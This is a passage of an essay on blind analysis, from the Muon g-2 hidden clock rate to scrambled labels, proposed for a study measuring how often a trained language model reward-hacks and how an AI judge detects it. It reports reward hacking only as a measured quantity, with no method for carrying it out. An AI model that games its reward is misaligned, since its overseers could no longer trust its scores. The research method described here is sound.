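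In the hidden offset method, a computer adds a secret constant to the result. The analysts can check whether the result stays stable when they change the settings, but they don't know the true result. Searches for rare events often use a hidden signal region. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes a search for the decay of a particle called the kaon into a muon and an electron. The physicists knew which range of masses and momenta this decay would produce, and kept all events in that range hidden until they had nearly finished the analysis. Analysts can hide a larger region than they need, so that they can still adjust the final limits of the signal region without bias.

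When a study has groups, a computer can scramble the labels. Analysts then work with real measurements, but any difference they see between the groups is meaningless.

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, hid its result by altering the clock that timed its measurements. A muon is a heavier relative of the electron and behaves like a tiny magnet. The physicists kept muons circling in a magnetic field and measured how fast their magnetic axes turned, because a departure from the predicted speed could be a sign of unknown particles. The clock would normally tick 40 million times a second, but Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* that it ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 million.

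*Status of the Fermilab Muon g-2 Experiment* (2022) reports that only two people, both outside the collaboration, knew the clock's true rate. *Alignment of the straw tracking detectors for the Fermilab Muon g-2 experiment* (2020) reports that independent Fermilab scientists checked the clock weekly in its locked and covered crate. The analysts converted ticks into seconds as if the clock ran at its normal rate, so every frequency they calculated was too high by an unknown 25 to 75 parts per million. The earlier Brookhaven result had differed from theory by only 2.4 parts per million, so the physicists couldn't tell whether they were confirming it. Their consistency checks still worked because the slow clock changed all the measured times by the same factor.

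Five teams analysed the final data, each with a further secret offset in its software. Shortly before the end, they switched to a common secret offset and compared their results. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb*, report that this comparison exposed minor faults in two of the seven analyses included in the final average. The teams fixed the faults while the clock rate was still secret, and the fixes changed the results by a few parts per billion.

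The collaboration learned the true clock rate only after it had frozen every part of the analysis. The unblinding meeting took place on 20 May 2025 (Lusiani, 2025). In June, the collaboration announced a value of 0.001165920705 for the muon's magnetic anomaly, with an uncertainty of 127 parts per billion. Charity's *Highlights from muon g-2* reports that this value agrees with the current theoretical prediction. In 2021, the combined measurements had disagreed with the prediction at the time by 4.2 standard deviations. The measured value has remained stable since then, and the agreement came from a new method of calculating the prediction.

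The experiment shows that blind debugging is practical even for a collaboration of 176 people, but not that the result would have been wrong without it. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) argues that physicists accept real drawbacks to prevent a bias that may not exist. Hiding data can make systematic errors harder to find and can keep physicists from noticing unexpected events. The paper also points out that large historical shifts in some measured values coincided with better techniques, which could explain the shifts without any bias. These objections apply less to the reward-hacking study, because its reviewers can still read the answers in full and everyone can look for surprises after unblinding.

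### A hidden offset for the hacking rate

Psychologist Robert MacCoun and physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis outside physics in a 2015 essay in *Nature* (Stanford University, 2015). MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) saw two obstacles: the masked data must keep the features analysts need, and researchers have little reason to adopt a method that may make a desirable result harder to obtain.

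A hidden offset would be easy to program for the reward-hacking study. Suppose the new method lowers the hacking rate by 4 points, and the script adds a secret 7 points to the difference before displaying it. The team sees an increase of 3 points with a standard error of 1.2, and can't tell whether the method worked. Two analysts who write their code separately can still compare their masked results. If one gets 3.0 and the other 5.5, at least one program has an error.

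But the offset gives less protection here than it did at Fermilab, because the alignment team knows that it wants a lower number. In the earlier example, excluding refusals raises the trained model's hacking rate from 16% to 17.8%. The displayed difference would then rise from 3.0 to 4.8, so the team could see that this exclusion makes the method look worse. The muon physicists could also see which way a change moved their result, but they couldn't tell whether this brought it closer to the theoretical value.

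*Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) suggests a second offset to hide how the result shifts when the analysis changes. The script could draw a new offset for every version of the code, but the team then couldn't see whether a correction had changed the result. The script would also have to hide the p-value and the rates of individual copies. Physicists don't use hidden offsets for significance tests, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020).

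Scrambled labels seem better suited to this study. The script randomly labels ten of the 20 copies A and the other ten B, regardless of their true conditions. The team can then produce every table and graph in the final report, much as a trial statistician can with dummy treatment codes. The team can't use the results to choose a favourable rule, because neither label stands for the new method.

Repeated scrambling can also expose errors in the test. A correct test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 50 of 1,000 scrambles. If the method has no effect and the code wrongly treats all answers as independent, the count would be around 190. The team could fix this mistake before the key holder releases any labels.

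Scrambling can't reveal a fault that occurs mainly in one condition. To look for one, the team could adapt the hidden signal region method by adding 100 control questions about code, with nothing to repair and no score to game. The team could examine the answers with their true labels, because any hack the judge reports there is a false alarm. If the judge raised false alarms on 2% of the baseline's answers and 8% of the trained model's, the team would know, without having seen the main result, that the judge treats the conditions differently. The control questions take extra computing time, and they can't show how many real hacks the judge misses.

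### What AI studies have masked so far

Several AI studies from 2026 hid the conditions from the people or models that scored the outputs. The nearest precedent, *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026), tested whether rewards can teach a language model to judge if the evidence for an answer is sufficient. The researchers froze their main predictions and thresholds on 1 September, before they had formal results. AI raters in two separate sessions then scored the outputs without seeing the names of the models or conditions. They saw only the final part of each answer, not the reasoning before it, which could reveal the condition. Hiding the reasoning would be a poor choice in a study of reward hacking, because the reasoning may contain the clearest evidence of a hack.

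The human evaluators in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) knew only that they were comparing two AI systems for psychiatric conversations. The researchers labelled transcripts with random codes, removed formatting marks and information about length, and never gave the same evaluator both transcripts of a matched pair. In *PROMPT* (2026), a randomised comparison of instructions for a medical AI system, scoring was also blind to which prompt had produced each answer.

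Researchers can also blind automated detectors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) withheld the hidden scores and the list of training runs from the AI systems that searched for reward hacking. This prevented the detectors from using the answers, but it didn't blind the researchers.

Other studies also controlled when the researchers saw the results. For *Gubernaut* (2026), a study of software that regulates simulated emotions in AI agents, the researchers locked their criteria on 10 June and unblinded the results the next day. Before unblinding, they used hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the transcripts since the judging. *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning* (2026) separated planning from results less completely. When its researchers fixed the plan for a further test comparing two models, they had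 already inspected one model's scores. They disclosed this, and they couldn't yet have known the outcome of the comparison.

In these studies, masking protected the scores or the timing of the analysis. None describes a team that revised its filtering and scoring rules on masked outputs, locked the rules, and only then received the condition labels. That full procedure is still a proposal for alignment experiments and has no track record there.

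MacCoun and Perlmutter wanted researchers to test how well different blinding methods work, and an alignment team could do this with modest effort. The team could plant faults in the parser and the judge, then give the same answers to two groups of reviewers and show the condition labels to only one group. Comparing the groups would show whether blinded reviewers miss more of the faults, and whether reviewers who see the labels choose rules that favour the new method.
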